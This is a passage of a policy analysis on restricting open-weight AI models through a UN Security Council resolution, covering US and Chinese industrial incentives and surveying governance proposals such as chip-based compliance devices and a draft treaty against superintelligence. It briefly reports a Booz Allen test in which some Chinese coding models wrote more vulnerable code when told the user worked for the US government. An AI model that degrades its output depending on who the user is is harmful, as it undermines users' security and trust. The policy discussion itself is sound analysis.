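Industrial interests can also lead a government to restrict open-weight models, because a company that sells closed models gains customers when free competitors disappear. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. Mozilla has long promoted open-source software, so he is not neutral. However, a company might also lobby against open models because it believed they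 were dangerous, and OpenAI and Google signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

The details of a company's proposal are better evidence of its motive than the fact that it lobbies. The compulsory reviews that Amodei wants would burden Anthropic, though probably less than they would burden its open-weight competitors. A government that adopted them could be both acting on a real danger and helping its largest exporters.

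American developers of closed models would probably gain from a worldwide restriction on publishing model weights, but the Trump administration has not so far supported international limits. It exempted open models from review and rejected global rules. Webster and Xu noted in July that officials were debating ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese models in the United States. The Manhattan Institute makes a security argument for doing so, citing a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the American government. A national ban on Chinese models would also help the American closed developers, without giving the Council any power over them.

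In China, the interest in control comes partly from the state, which wants to keep leading technology from leaving the country. A rule requiring every country to license its weights would make China's own licences look normal. The commerce ministry said in October that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control, according to ITHome. That offer is general, but it suggests the government is not determined to keep all weights free.

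The companies' incentives may also change. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones, Webster and Xu recall. Openness helped it win users when it was little known. Now that K3 has made Moonshot famous, it charges the larger hosts. If more Chinese developers do the same, they will have less to lose from a licensing rule, and some might welcome one that slowed newer rivals.

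A permanent member's stake in AI does not by itself predict how it will vote. A government may resist a limit on publishing model weights if its successful developers are open, and may favour one if they are closed. The United States has both kinds of company, and China increasingly does too.

### Proposals for an instrument

Amodei's ban on using AI to make biological weapons is the closest published proposal to a Resolution 1540 for AI, but it would not regulate the models themselves. Other writers have proposed ways to govern models, though most of their proposals rely on new treaties or agencies.

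*Beyond the Binary* suggests that existing bodies, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and a UN working group on biological risks, could develop common tests for AI models, share information and publish guidance on safeguards. A duty to test models would then have agreed standards, and governments could take part without a Security Council vote. But the guidance would not be binding, and the treaty against biological weapons has no inspectorate to apply it.

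*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. The paper proposes an international agency that would set standards and check compliance, partly through devices built into AI chips. These devices could confirm that a computer was following the rules without revealing the data on it. A state that broke the rules would first have to correct the violation and accept closer monitoring. In serious cases the agency would refer the state to an enforcement body, as the International Atomic Energy Agency refers states to the Security Council.

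If the referral went to the Council, any permanent member could veto action against itself. The proposal also includes penalties that need no Council vote, such as export controls and loss of access to shared computing power. These could supply the penalty missing from the payoff game. They would work best against states that depend on other countries' chips, which for now include China but not the United States. Chips already in use would lack the devices, and small models run on ordinary computers would not be covered. The paper warns that diplomacy may be too slow for AI and that industry may capture the regulator.

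*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the clearest case for common interest between rivals. It compares AI with nuclear material, which the great powers agreed to keep from terrorists despite their hostility, and proposes guarding chips, research secrets and model weights, and building safeguards into models. The comparison strongly supports the duty to secure unreleased weights, but it fits open models badly, because weapons-grade uranium is scarce and hard to make, while anyone can copy a published file. To control open models, governments would have to prevent their publication, and the great powers' interests diverge on that point.

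The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest. It would forbid its parties to develop AI far beyond human ability, put chips that could be used to build such AI under international supervision, and deny those chips to countries that do not join. No permanent member could veto the treaty, but it would need the United States and China to join, and both would give up much more than open models. It is therefore a poor guide to what a Council resolution on weapons could achieve.

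*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) raises a difficulty for all these plans. It observes that AI companies can now change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules, partly by deciding whether and how to release a model. A resolution that named particular models would be out of date before most states had passed laws to implement it. One that described a result, such as giving a non-specialist substantial help with a biological weapon, would last longer but leave more room for argument.

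A narrower route is for Washington and Beijing to agree first on how to test open models for biological risk. In a policy brief on biological weapons, Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, warns that non-state actors could exploit gaps in the oversight of model weights shared on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. It also notes that the World Health Organization is poorly placed to monitor outbreaks without American leadership and money. A bilateral agreement would leave out France, Britain and Russia, but it could become the basis for a resolution.

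Resolution 1540 began in a similar way. President George W. Bush announced in 2003 that the United States would seek such a resolution, and from December the five permanent members discussed an American draft among themselves for months before showing it to the elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. This let the five resolve their objections in private. The United States, which wrote that draft, is now the government with the strongest doubts about international regulation, so an AI resolution would need another sponsor. France is the most obvious candidate because it convened the September meeting.
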